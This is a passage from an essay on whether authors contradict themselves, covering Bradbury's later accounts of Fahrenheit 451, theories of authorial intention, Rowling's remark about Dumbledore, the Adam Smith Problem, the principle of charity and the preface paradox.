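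The broader denials are harder to reconcile with what he said before. "Fahrenheit's not about censorship" contradicts the 1979 Coda if he used the word in the same sense both times. In the Coda he called the people who tampered with his work "butcher/censors", and most of them did not work for the state. He did not contradict himself if he later meant only government censorship, or meant that censorship was not the main subject. "I wasn't worried about freedom" is harder to defend, because in the 1956 broadcast he said that he had been worried about book burning in the early 1950s. Someone worried about book burning is normally worried about freedom, though he may have feared for people's ability to think rather than for their legal freedom. Taken literally, the later remark contradicts the broadcast, but he was probably exaggerating to make his point about television.

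### What his later word is worth

If Bradbury only decided in the 1990s that the novel was about television, that would not change what he meant in 1953. On Grice's analysis, what a speaker means depends on the intentions he speaks with, and Bradbury could not have written the novel with an intention he did not yet have. In 2007 he could regret what he had meant, revise the text or write a new preface. But a revision or preface would say something new, which readers could compare with the old edition.

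The critic E. D. Hirsch made a similar point in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) when he distinguished a text's meaning from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to something else, such as a later reader's concerns. Significance can change even for the author. Matthew Arnold came to dislike his poem *Empedocles on Etna* and left it out of a collection in 1853. If his change of feeling had changed what the poem meant, he would have had no reason to reject it. Some of Bradbury's later remarks may also be about significance. When he called political correctness the real enemy in 1994, he was applying the novel to the politics of the day.

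Bradbury's later reports are still evidence of what he intended in 1953, since only he had direct knowledge of it. But he was recalling his own thoughts after half a century. Straight Dope's *Fahrenheit 451 was misinterpreted?*, a forum discussion of the LA Weekly article, begins with a reader who doubts that Bradbury wrote an anti-television novel when televisions were still uncommon, and who suspects he only wished in hindsight that he had. Bradbury also had a reason to prefer the later account, because it let him claim to have predicted the flat screens that hung on living-room walls by 2007. There was a huge one in the room where Johnston interviewed him.

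Evidence from the 1950s removes most of this doubt. Johnston quotes a 1951 letter in which Bradbury told the writer Richard Matheson that radio was making it hard for people "to sit down and get into a novel again". The novel itself includes Mildred's wall screens. When it came out, a New York Times reviewer accused Bradbury of "virulent hatred" for radio, television, most films, sport and cars. So at least one reader had found an attack on television in the book decades before Bradbury had any reason to change his account of it.

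Johnston also makes the stronger claim that Bradbury was "far more concerned" with television than with a heavy-handed government when he wrote the book. In the quotations from that time, Bradbury doesn't say which concerned him more. He spoke of book burning in the 1956 broadcast, only three years after publication, when his memory was fresher. His 2007 account is good evidence that television was one of his concerns, but weak evidence that it was the main one.

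### Whether the author decides what a book means

Even if readers knew exactly what Bradbury intended, they might disagree about whether his intention settles what the novel means. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention does not settle what a work means. If a poet succeeded in doing what he intended, they argued, the poem shows it, and if he failed, asking him reveals only what he wanted to write. They discussed a line about mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" that may allude to a poem by John Donne. Eliot was still alive, so a critic could have asked him, but they thought his answer would have nothing to do with the poem.

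On their view, Bradbury's interviews and his Coda have no special authority. Critics should look at the firemen, the wall screens and Beatty's speech, which support reading the novel as about both censorship and television. Kahan also departs from Bradbury's statements when he considers which character speaks for the author. Bradbury said he identified with Faber, but Kahan thinks Montag better expresses Bradbury's views on literature.

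The main difficulty for Wimsatt and Beardsley is irony. In 1702 Daniel Defoe anonymously published a pamphlet, *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, that called for the harsh suppression of Protestants outside the Church of England. He was one of those Protestants and meant to mock their enemies, but some readers thought he was serious. A sincere bigot could have written the same sentences, so it is hard to explain why the pamphlet is satire without mentioning Defoe's intention. Wimsatt and Beardsley could reply that public facts about the period and the genre are enough, but such facts help mainly because they show what the author probably intended.

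Hirsch held that a text means what its author meant by it, as long as readers can get that meaning from the words. His best argument is that the same words can usually mean several things, and without the author critics have no way to say which reading is correct. On this view, both censorship and television belong to the novel's meaning if Bradbury meant to write about both in 1953, and anything he said afterwards is only evidence of what he meant then. It also doesn't matter that Bradbury had never seen a cable news channel, because Hirsch thought an author could mean a whole type of thing, including examples he hadn't thought of.

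The usual objection to Hirsch is that authors make mistakes. Someone who writes "uninterested" when he means "impartial" does not make the word mean "impartial". Hirsch can answer that readers couldn't get that meaning from the word, but then the rules of the language, and not just the author, help determine what a text means.

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels went further in "Against Theory" (1982). They argued that a text's meaning and its author's intended meaning are the same thing, so it makes no sense to ask how to get from one to the other. They imagined a walker on a beach who finds a verse of Wordsworth written in the sand, then sees a wave leave the next verse behind. They claimed that if she decides the verses are an accident, the marks only look like words. The philosopher John Searle replied that they had confused sentence meaning with speaker meaning. In his view, the marks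 still form English sentences that she can understand, even if nobody meant anything by them.

Knapp and Michaels's view implies that the novel means whatever Bradbury intended in 1953, but it does not help in choosing between his accounts. Oddly, it also implies that the words "sick man" in the censored edition that students read mean what Ballantine's editors intended, although Bradbury's name was on the cover.

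The philosopher Noël Carroll defended a more moderate view, actual intentionalism, which holds that the author's real intention decides between readings the text can support. He compared reading to conversation, and thought that readers want to know what an author means, just as listeners want to know what a speaker means and not only what the words could mean. Some critics praise *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, a famously bad 1950s film by Ed Wood, as a deliberate attack on Hollywood's conventions. Carroll objected that Wood was trying to make an ordinary film and did it badly.

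Carroll's view gives Bradbury's later statements some weight. On this view, readers who want to know how much the novel is about television should consult those statements, along with the 1951 letter and the 1956 broadcast. But Bradbury can't make the novel stop being about censorship, since its firemen burn books by law. The text also doesn't fully support reading it as an attack on television itself, since Faber tells Montag that television could convey the same "infinite detail and awareness" as books. One objection to Carroll is that an author isn't in conversation with his readers, who usually can't ask him to clarify. Another is that Carroll needs a way to find out what the text can support before he consults the author. If critics can do that without the author, it is less clear why they need him for the rest. Carroll can reply that they need the author when the text supports several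 readings, as it does here.

Jerrold Levinson, also a philosopher, proposed hypothetical intentionalism, the view that a work means what an informed reader would most reasonably think its author intended. The reader may use the text, the author's earlier published work and public facts about the period, but not his private papers or his own statements of what he meant. Levinson argues that literature is a public activity. An author who publishes a novel offers it to readers to interpret, and they shouldn't need his diary to understand it.

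An informed reader in 1953 would have known about McCarthy and the spread of television, and could have read "The Pedestrian", but she could not have used the letter to Matheson or the 2007 interview. She would probably have concluded that Bradbury was attacking both book burning and mass entertainment. If he secretly cared only about television, her conclusion would be wrong about Bradbury but still right on Levinson's view. Critics such as Carroll find this strange, because a hypothesis about someone's intention is normally an attempt to get it right, and they see no reason to keep it once better evidence has shown that it is false. Levinson answers that the hypothesis is about the work, and that readers are entitled to judge a work by what its author made public. That seems reasonable for evaluating a novel, but less so for accusing the novelist of contradicting himself, since that accusation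 depends on his actual intention.

### Rowling and Dumbledore

J. K. Rowling published the last of her seven Harry Potter novels in the summer of 2007. On 19 October that year, at Carnegie Hall in New York, a fan asked her whether Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster of Harry's school, had ever been in love. ABC News' *Rowling Lets Dumbledore Out of the Closet* (2007) quotes her reply as "Dumbledore is gay, actually." MTV's *'Harry Potter' Author J.K. Rowling Outs Dumbledore At New York Event* quotes it as "I always thought of Dumbledore as gay", and reports that she said he had fallen in love with another wizard, Gellert Grindelwald. The fan site The Leaky Cauldron's *J. K. Rowling at Carnegie Hall Reveals Dumbledore is Gay* (2007) includes a transcript but warns that it may contain small errors in phrasing.

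"I always thought of Dumbledore as gay" is a report about Rowling's past thoughts, like Bradbury's remark that he had been worried about book burning. It is false if she first had the idea that evening. "Dumbledore is gay, actually" could also be a report, but it could instead be an addition to the fiction. When a novelist writes that a character has red hair, that becomes true in the story. If Rowling was doing the same thing from the stage, what would matter is whether she could still add to a finished series by talking about it, not when she first had the idea.

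Some evidence supports the first reading. *Dumbledore was gay, says 'Potter' author* (Cheeser, 2007) reports that Rowling told the audience that a script for the sixth film had Dumbledore reminisce about a woman he had loved. She said she had crossed this out and written "Dumbledore is gay" in the margin. If so, she had the idea before the question, though not necessarily before she finished the novels. At a press conference in Toronto a few days later, which Accio Quote! transcribes, she said nobody had asked her that question before. The Advocate (2007) quotes a line from the final novel in which Dumbledore tells Harry how another man's ideas "caught me, Harry, inflamed me". The line fits a love affair, but also a young man's enthusiasm for a clever friend.

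Rowling's statement about Dumbledore didn't contradict the novels, because nothing in them rules it out, but the theories still differ on its effect. For Wimsatt and Beardsley, it doesn't establish anything about Dumbledore in the books. Carroll could accept it as evidence of an intention that the text can support. Levinson's informed reader would have to rely on the novels, where the evidence is thin. The Free Library of Philadelphia's *Extra-Textual Outing of Fictional Character Makes International Headlines* (2007) quotes a student, Louis Peitzman, whose view was closest to Wimsatt and Beardsley's: "Saying it now doesn't change the way it was written."

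Bradbury also added to his fiction later, but in a separate work. In the novel, Montag's young neighbour Clarisse disappears, and Mildred says that a car killed her. François Truffaut's 1966 film kept her alive, and Bradbury liked this so much that he did the same in his own stage version. The play and the novel tell different stories, so he did not contradict himself about Clarisse. The same defence doesn't work for his 2007 remarks, because they were about why he had written the novel, which he was not free to make up.

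No experiment seems to have tested how readers respond to an author's later account of a work. In the experiments on denials described earlier, people who read a speaker's denial became more likely to accept his new account of what he had meant. But those denials concerned single remarks in short exchanges, not a novel that readers had been interpreting for decades. The students at UCLA kept insisting on their own reading even when Bradbury was in the room.

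## Adam Smith's two books and the presumption that an author is consistent

Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher whom many regard as the founder of economics, published two major books. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) he explained moral judgement by sympathy. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he explained how countries grow rich, relying largely on people's pursuit of their own interests. Several nineteenth-century German scholars thought the two books contradicted each other, and historians still call the question *das Adam Smith Problem*. Smith left no interviews like Bradbury's, so readers had to decide from the books and a few other documents whether he had contradicted himself, and how hard to look for a reading on which he hadn't.

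### The journey to France

*Das Charles Darwin Problem* (2012) quotes the first sentence of the earlier book, in which Smith wrote that even a selfish man has "some principles in his nature" that make him care how others fare. In a famous passage of the later book, he wrote that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence.

The German economist Bruno Hildebrand attacked Smith in 1848. Montes (2003), in *Das Adam Smith Problem*, quotes his complaint that Smith's school wanted to turn political economy into "a mere natural history of egoism". The hostility was partly political, because Britain dominated world manufacturing and the economist Friedrich List had argued that Smith's doctrine of free trade kept poorer countries from catching up. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith, the German Historical School, and Walter Eucken*,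 many German intellectuals feared that free trade would mean the triumph of a selfish philosophy rooted in French materialism.

In 1853 Karl Knies, another economist, suggested that Smith's stay in France might explain his two conflicting views. Smith had lived there from 1764 to 1766 as tutor to a young duke, between the publication of the two books, and Knies did not think the timing was a coincidence. In 1877 Lujo Brentano attributed the change in Smith's views to the philosopher Helvétius, who traced all human conduct to self-interest. A year later Witold von Skarżyński claimed, in a book that a university had already rejected as a thesis, that Smith had turned from an idealist into a materialist in France.

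Most people who wrote about *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in German had not read it, according to Tribe (2008), in *"Das Adam Smith Problem" and the origins of modern Smith scholarship*. Two German translations appeared in the eighteenth century, but there was no new one until 1926, and in 1877 even the Smith scholar August Oncken believed that none existed. Many Germans relied instead on the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, whose account of Smith appeared in German in 1861. Buckle thought that Smith had deliberately studied the sympathetic side of human nature in one book and the selfish side in the other, as a geometer sets aside some premises to make the rest easier to handle. Skarżyński kept Buckle's sharp contrast between the books but rejected his explanation that Smith had planned it.

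Some of Smith's critics were also attacking a claim he had not made, because of a mistranslation. Smith wrote that a person who pursues his own interest "frequently" promotes the interest of society. Max Stirner's German version omitted "frequently", which turned the sentence into a general claim about what happens when everyone pursues his own interest. Knies noticed the omission and pointed to several passages in which Smith contrasts private interests with the common good.

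### Evidence from before and after the journey

In 1896 the economist Edwin Cannan published a student's notes on lectures that Smith gave in Glasgow shortly before he left for France. The notes contain many of the arguments of *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith's friend and former student John Millar had already reported that the lectures contained the substance of the book. Smith's first biographer had also quoted a paper from 1755 in which Smith claimed some of the book's main ideas as his own. Skarżyński had refused to accept either report, but he could not have dismissed the notes so easily.

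France did influence Smith's economics. The economist C. F. Bastable compared the lecture notes with the book in 1899 and found that Smith discussed only wages as a component of price in the lectures, but added profit and rent in the book. Bastable thought Smith had taken this addition from the Physiocrats, French economists he met in Paris. But Smith could have borrowed a theory of prices without changing his view of human nature.

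Oncken, who had become Smith's main German defender, added several objections in 1898. Neither the Physiocrats' later works nor anything Smith told his friend David Hume mentions a conversion. The catalogue of Smith's library lists nothing by Helvétius, but this is weak evidence, since Smith knew Helvétius and could have borrowed his books. Smith also published a new edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1767, soon after he came home. Oncken thought Smith had strengthened its criticism of writers who reduce virtue to self-love, while Walther Eckstein, who later compared all six editions, found only very minor changes. On either account, Smith reissued a book that his supposed conversion should have made him reject.

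Smith kept revising *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* until the end of his life. In 1785 he promised his publisher a sixth edition with "a few alterations", all minor, but the revision grew, and almost a third of the final text dates from it. The edition appeared in 1790, a few weeks before he died. In a notice at the front, Smith recalled that he had ended the first edition by promising a further work on law and government, and said he had partly kept this promise in *The Wealth of Nations*. Like Bradbury in 2007, he was giving a later account of his own work, but his promise had been in print since 1759.

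The economist Jacob Viner was less impressed by the revision, because Smith was "elderly and unwell" when he made it. Montes concedes that Smith misremembered some classical anecdotes in the new material, but does not think this is a good reason to disregard it.

All this makes it very unlikely that Smith changed his mind in France, but it doesn't show that the books are consistent. An author who changes his mind can avoid contradicting himself by withdrawing what he said before. Smith instead published *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* twice more after *The Wealth of Nations* came out. If the two books conflict, a change of mind doesn't excuse him, because he stood by both for fourteen years.

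### Sympathy, self-interest and the tension that remains

Much of the apparent conflict comes from reading "sympathy" as kindness. Smith used the word to mean sharing any feeling of another person by imagining oneself in that person's situation. On his account, we approve of someone's action when we sympathize, in this sense, with the feelings behind it. We can therefore approve of a baker who looks after her own business, even though she isn't being kind to anyone. Eckstein insisted that Smith never equated sympathy with benevolence.

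"Self-interest" need not mean selfishness either. Richard Zeyss in 1889 and Glenn Morrow in the 1920s identified the self-interest of *The Wealth of Nations* with prudence, which Smith had praised as a virtue in the earlier book. Morrow meant qualities such as thrift and hard work, which people should exercise within the limits of justice.

Brentano's main quotation also proves less than he thought. It comes from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where Smith rejects theories that derive all our sentiments from self-love. This would contradict *The Wealth of Nations* only if Smith claimed there that people always act from self-love. His claim was that self-interest explains why tradesmen supply us with dinner, and a baker can sell bread for profit and still grieve for a neighbour.

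D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, who edited the standard 1976 edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, called the dispute "a pseudo-problem based on ignorance and misunderstanding". In their view, Smith used sympathy to explain how people judge actions, not why they act, so the two books address different questions. Montes objects that this is too narrow, because Smith also thought that sympathy moves people to act. If he is right, both books are partly about motives, and any defence of Smith's consistency has to be more modest. Russell Nieli offered one such defence in 1986, arguing that people owe love and benevolence mainly to those close to them, and deal with strangers in the market out of self-interest. Montes replies that Nieli has again substituted benevolence for Smith's sympathy.

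Viner saw a different conflict between the books. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith often describes the world as a harmonious order that God designed for human happiness. Montes counts 53 uses of "Nature" with a capital N and 25 of "God". *The Wealth of Nations* contains almost no such language, and in it Smith describes many ways in which merchants and manufacturers profit at the public's expense. Viner thought these differences were "impossible of reconciliation". They are if Smith meant that private interests always harmonise, but if he meant that they do so on the whole, he could consistently acknowledge many harmful monopolies.

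Some scholars still find the proposed solutions inadequate. Spencer Pack argued in 1997 that the problem has only partial solutions, and James Otteson in 2000 that the usual ones rest on insufficient grounds. The historian Knud Haakonssen dismissed the problem in 1981 as an "old hobby-horse" and later decided that it was "still good for another round". One real difficulty is that Smith made sympathy central to moral life and then hardly used it in a long book about how people deal with each other. This omission is not a statement, so it can't contradict anything, but it leaves readers to guess how he would have joined the two accounts. Economists have a similar difficulty with their own theories, and Gold (2021), in *How should we reconcile self-regarding and pro-social motivations?*, describes a renaissance of the problem.

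### Davidson and the principle of charity

Defenders of Smith took trouble to find senses of his words on which he came out consistent. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a general reason for reading people in this way, which is that otherwise we could not attribute beliefs to them at all. He called his thought experiment radical interpretation. An interpreter meets a speaker, Kurt, whose language she does not know, and she has no dictionary. Davidson thought she could proceed roughly as follows:

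1. She works out which sentences Kurt holds true. She can often tell that he sincerely accepts a sentence before she knows what it means.
2. She looks for words that behave like "and", "not" and "all". If Kurt usually rejects a sentence when he accepts the same sentence with "nicht" added, "nicht" probably means "not".
3. She notes when he accepts sentences whose truth seems to vary with his surroundings. He accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is dry.
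4. She still can't conclude that "Es regnet" means that it is raining. Perhaps it means that it is snowing, and Kurt always mistakes rain for snow. Whether he accepts a sentence depends both on what it means and on what he believes, and she knows neither.
5. She therefore assumes that he is mostly right about what he can plainly see. With his beliefs provisionally fixed, she can work out what his sentences mean.
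6. She extends her translations to sentences about things further away, and revises them as he says more. She attributes a mistake to him where she can explain it, for example by poor light.

The interpreter applies the principle of charity in the fifth step, when she assumes that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true, and in the second, when she assumes that they are mostly consistent. If he accepted "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" on all the same occasions, she would have no reason to think that "nicht" meant "not", or that he had any beliefs about rain. For Davidson, then, an interpreter needs charity because without it she would have no evidence about what anyone meant.

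Davidson thought that speakers of the same language rely on charity too. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend, who can see it clearly, admires the "yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. He may have misjudged where the mast is, but he more probably uses the word a little differently from you. A reader who finds Smith praising sympathy in one book and self-interest in the other should likewise check what Smith meant by "sympathy" before deciding that he held conflicting beliefs.

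But Davidson's argument can't show that Smith was consistent. It applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, and Davidson accepted that people are sometimes irrational. Readers can attribute thousands of consistent beliefs to Smith from his books, so one contradiction between the two books would not stop anyone from understanding him.

Charity can also mislead readers who take it to mean that an author must agree with them. The economist George Stigler called self-interest the "crown jewel" of *The Wealth of Nations*, and an economist who shares his enthusiasm may credit Smith with a modern theory of markets. The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred a principle of humanity, on which we attribute to others the beliefs we would have in their circumstances. Readers of Smith would then ask what they would have believed in his circumstances, including his time at a Scottish university in the 1750s.

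### Skinner and Bevir on coherence

Historians of ideas disagree about how strongly to presume that an author is consistent. In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969), the British historian Quentin Skinner warned against a "mythology of coherence". He thought that historians often assume a great author must have had a system and treat apparent contradictions as obstacles to remove, so they may describe a set of thoughts that nobody ever had. Scholars of Machiavelli, for example, had tried to construct a scheme broad enough to contain both *The Prince* and the *Discourses*, instead of asking how his views had changed between them.

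In *Mind and Method in the History of Ideas*, a reply to Skinner and the historian J. G. A. Pocock, the political theorist Mark Bevir (1997) argued that Skinner confused beliefs with intentions. Skinner was mainly interested in what authors were doing when they wrote, such as warning, ridiculing or rejecting something. Such intentions often depend on desires, and desires can conflict without irrationality. Someone can want to eat chocolate for its taste and also want not to for the sake of her teeth, but she can't rationally believe both that she is eating it and that she isn't.

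Skinner and Bevir both use Thomas Hobbes as an example. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued from human psychology that people have selfish reasons to obey their ruler. The scholar F. C. Hood combined this argument with Hobbes's religious writings and concluded that Hobbes held a double theory, on which just people obey because God commands it and unjust people obey out of self-interest. Skinner objected that Hobbes meant to base the argument of *Leviathan* on human inclinations alone. Bevir accepts this as an account of what Hobbes was trying to do in the book. But Hobbes may have believed that people should obey for both reasons, and a historian who wants to know what he believed has to ask how the two reasons fitted together.

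Bevir gives two reasons for presuming that authors are consistent. The first resembles Davidson's. Saying that something is in a certain place has a meaning only because it normally rules out saying that it isn't there, so we can't make sense of people's words unless we presume that their beliefs normally rule out contradictory ones too. The second is that, although desires can change for no reason, someone who drops a belief implies that it was wrong, and we expect her to have a reason for thinking so. Historians should therefore presume that an author's beliefs stayed the same unless something changed them.

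Evidence can overturn this presumption. Bevir distinguishes it from an expectation, which rests on experience. A juror may know that most defendants are guilty and still presume that this one is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. Similarly, a historian may expect contradictions from a careless author but should still begin by looking for a consistent reading.

The German scholars who claimed that Smith got his new opinions in France were in effect following Bevir's rule about time. They thought his beliefs had changed, so they looked for a reason and settled on the influence of Helvétius. The lecture notes showed that they had the facts wrong. Skinner's criticism applies better to Buckle, who made Smith consistent by crediting him with a plan to study human nature in two halves, even though Smith had discussed prudence in the half that was supposedly about sympathy. The milder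 view that the books belong to one unfinished project has much better support, because Smith announced the project in 1759 and returned to it in 1790.

Bevir's rule is less useful for deciding how much evidence is enough to defeat the presumption. It also lets historians attribute beliefs that an author never expressed. If someone believed that people need social stability to flourish and that anarchism always destroys it, Bevir thinks we can probably conclude that he thought anarchism was bad. That seems reasonable when the inference is so short. But over hundreds of pages, an author can easily fail to draw a conclusion from his own premises or miss a conflict between them, and a historian who fills every gap for him will not discover these failures. Bevir says that in practice his historical work and that of his opponents differ only by degree, and he accepts that some of the historians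 Skinner criticised had gone too far.

### Contradictions as signals

Leo Strauss thought that some contradictions are deliberate. In *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1952), he argued that philosophers who risked punishment for their opinions often wrote for two audiences. They repeated orthodox views for the censors and most other readers, and contradicted those views in a few inconspicuous places for careful readers. Strauss held that if a master of writing makes a blunder that would embarrass a clever schoolboy, we may reasonably assume that he did it on purpose. Maimonides had listed concealment among the causes of contradiction in books, and when two statements in his works conflicted, Strauss took the rarer one to be what Maimonides believed.

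A simple explanation for the religious language in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* is that Smith, as a lecturer, used the vocabulary his audience expected. He cared about public opinion, and many of the students who heard his lectures were going into the church. These facts also fit a more complicated explanation, that the religious language was a disguise and the nearly godless *Wealth of Nations* shows what he really thought. Montes argues that one could delete all of the religious language without changing the content of the book.

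It is hard to say what would refute the Straussian reading. Its defenders can treat Smith's frequent mentions of God as self-protection and any later silence as a hint. Skinner complained in 1969 that Strauss had made his method almost immune to criticism, since anyone who failed to see the hidden message counted as a careless reader. Strauss did restrict the method to authors who wrote under persecution, and he forbade it where it would be less exact than an ordinary reading. Evidence from outside the disputed passages would also help, such as a private letter or an announcement like the one in Maimonides's introduction, though Smith made no such announcement.

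### What readers notice

Philosophers and historians argue about how people should interpret each other, and psychologists have tested a little of how people actually do it. *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation* (Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who says, "Napoleon betrayed his fellow animals." A charitable listener takes this to be about the pig in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, not the French emperor. The paper's experiments tested the related idea that people expect others to draw the same conclusions as they would from the same evidence.

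Their first study had 232 participants after exclusions. Each read six short dialogues with dubious arguments, such as that a policy is safe because nobody has found any harm in it. They then read four more in which a friend or enemy, who was either a doctor or a musician, recommended an invented medical product. Half the participants rated from 0 to 100 how convinced they were, and the other half rated how convinced a character in the dialogue should be. The average ratings for oneself and for the character were 46 and 47 for the dubious arguments, and 49 and 48 for the recommendations. The researchers calculated that these results were more than 20 times as likely if the groups did not meaningfully differ as if they did.

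However, the question about the character asked how convinced he *should* be. Someone who thinks an argument is weak will naturally say that nobody should find it convincing, even if she expects it to convince many people. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for paired answers, although different people answered the two questions, so the exact strength of the evidence is doubtful.

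In the second study, 100 British participants rated the expertise and trustworthiness of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition. They also guessed how a staunch supporter of each man would rate him. After that, they judged how appropriate a policy was, given that the politician had endorsed it, and guessed how the supporter would judge it. The researchers compared the answers with a model of how someone with those opinions of the politician ought to respond to the endorsement.

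| Whose judgement of the policy | Politician | Model's prediction | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | Sunak | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Participant's own | Starmer | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Imagined supporter's | Sunak | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Imagined supporter's | Starmer | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The answers follow the same pattern as the predictions, though they are all higher. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people expect their opponents to reason the same way they do, but from different starting points. However, participants could have produced similar numbers by assuming that supporters like whatever their man proposes. Neither study included a speaker who seemed to contradict himself, so neither tests whether people look for a consistent reading of such a speaker.

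Earlier experiments suggest that readers often miss contradictions. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read brief paragraphs that each contained two contradictory statements, and many didn't notice the conflict. When they later tried to recall the paragraph, those who had missed the conflict often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch simulated this with a model in which a reader gives more weight to statements that seem important. If she gives too much weight to her overall idea of the text, or to her prior beliefs, she loses statements that conflict with them. A reader who was sure that Smith preached selfishness could lose his remarks about justice in the same way.

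People also miss incoherence while they are talking. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, put pairs of students in separate rooms to chat by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Unknown to them, another pair was discussing a different cartoon. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software swapped partners between the pairs, so that each student received messages meant for someone else. When the researchers described this scenario to 20 other students and professors, all said that people would notice.

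Afterwards the participants had to say whether any of their messages had come from a stranger, and could win $3 for a correct answer. In the first study, where the pairs looked for differences in colour between their copies of the cartoon, 8 of the 19 participants in the analysis said no. In the second, where they discussed which of the famous people they would like to spend a day with, 5 of 15 said no. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, because 6 of 20 people whose chats had not been crossed said that theirs had. The samples were small, but inattention seems to explain the missed crossings better than a lack of clues does, because four judges who knew what to look for misclassified only 5 of the 40 crossed transcripts.

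Galantucci and Roberts suggest that listeners may explain away odd messages because they expect a partner to say something relevant. Hearers rely on the same expectation to work out implicatures. If so, charity helps people understand each other but also keeps them from noticing some of their misunderstandings.

These results weaken one of the arguments for Smith's consistency. Zeyss observed that nobody in Smith's lifetime, not even Hume, had pointed out a conflict between the two books. But people can overlook a contradiction within a single paragraph, and Smith's books run to hundreds of pages and appeared 17 years apart. Hume also had little time to notice one, since he died five months after *The Wealth of Nations* came out.

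## An author who says in the preface that the book contains errors

A common remark in prefaces suggests that a reasonable author can knowingly hold beliefs that cannot all be true, contrary to what defenders of Adam Smith assumed. In the preface to a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, R. L. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein" were not their fault. Many authors accept responsibility for any remaining errors, but Wilder implied that there were some. He presumably also believed each statement in the book, since he would have corrected any that he thought false.

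Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, used Wilder's remark to introduce a puzzle about rational belief. Suppose a historian has written a biography that makes 300 claims:

1. She has checked each claim and believes it.
2. Readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she believes that at least one claim in this book is false, and says so in the preface.
3. If all 300 claims are true, the preface is wrong. If the preface is right, at least one of the claims is false. The 301 statements therefore cannot all be true.

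Each belief seems reasonable, and she can see that together they are inconsistent. She asserts that she is wrong somewhere, which goes further than admitting she might be, as in "I believe there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong." If the claims are independent, dropping any one of the 301 statements would make the rest consistent, but she has no idea which claim to drop.

An author who says in her preface that the book contains errors seems to contradict herself, because she meant everything she wrote in the preface and the book and has withdrawn none of it. But a critic would gain nothing by pointing this out, because it would prove only that something in the book is false, which she has already admitted.

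Suppose each of the 300 claims in her book is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The preface is therefore about 95% likely to be right, and she should expect about three errors. Even with only 69 claims, the chance of a book with no errors would be slightly below half.

Errors often occur in groups, because one forged document can lead to 20 false claims. But the claims in a book are rarely so closely linked that either all are true or all are false. If hers were, the chance that all 300 were true would be 99%, and she would have no good reason to write her preface.

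### Responses to the paradox

Makinson's own solution was to distinguish a rational belief from a rational set of beliefs. He thought the example shows that each of the author's beliefs is rational, but not that the whole set is. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that she must change some belief to have a rational set. It is hard to see which one, because her statement in the preface is 95% likely to be true, and a claim dropped at random from the book would almost certainly be true as well.

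Other philosophers conclude that she needn't change anything, because rational beliefs don't all have to be consistent with one another. Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, notes that the paradox has often been used to support this view, although he thinks the inconsistency is avoidable. The view doesn't excuse every contradiction. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, reports Kolodny's argument that people don't need a separate rule against believing a statement and its negation, because the evidence can't support both and so at least one of the beliefs is already unreasonable. A defender of the historian could add that her case is different, because her evidence supports each of her 301 beliefs.

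However, anyone who lets her keep them all must restrict the rule that a person who believes two things may also believe them together. Applying that rule 299 times would take her from 300 separate claims to the belief that they are all true. Historians rely on the rule constantly. If she believes that a letter left London in March and that its addressee died in February, she concludes that he never read it. Without the rule, it is unclear why she may draw that conclusion, and she could answer a critic who found three conflicting claims in her book by saying that she never believed all three together. One reply is that combining two or three claims adds little risk of error, while combining 300 adds a lot. That seems right, but it amounts to judging beliefs by their probability.

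Some philosophers say that only degrees of belief have to cohere. A historian can be 99% confident of each claim in a book, 5% confident that they are all true, and 95% confident that at least one is false. These numbers obey the laws of probability, so on this view there is no conflict to explain. Jacquette describes the author in the paradox as thinking it highly probable that everything in the book is true and also highly probable that the book contains errors. That would be incoherent, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. But the historian needs a high probability only for each claim separately.

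Her book states its claims without degrees of confidence, however, and readers want to know whether she believes them. If believing a claim means being at least 90% confident of it, she believes all 300 claims and the preface, so the paradox returns. If it means being completely certain, she believes almost nothing in her book. We could stop talking about belief and talk only about degrees of confidence, but lying would then be harder to define, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

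A third group of philosophers say that the historian accepts her claims without fully believing them. Accepting a claim in this sense means treating it as true for some purpose, as a defence lawyer treats her client as innocent in order to defend him. If the historian only accepts the 300 claims for the purpose of writing the book, the statement in the preface is the only one of the 301 that she fully believes, so her beliefs don't conflict.

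This reply works only for books. Makinson also considers a philosopher who says that some of his present philosophical beliefs will turn out to be incorrect, and who is talking about what he believes, not what he has accepted in order to write something. Weisberg's *The Preface Paradox* extends the puzzle to everything a person believes. Everybody has some false beliefs, and anyone who realises this about herself is in the historian's position, even if she hasn't written a book.

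The reply also leaves the historian's assertions in conflict, because she asserted every claim, even if she merely accepted it. Degrees of belief probably best explain why her attitude is sensible, but they don't remove this conflict either. Her preface doesn't withdraw any particular claim, so she still has to correct any that a reader shows to be false.

### When a particular claim turns out to be false

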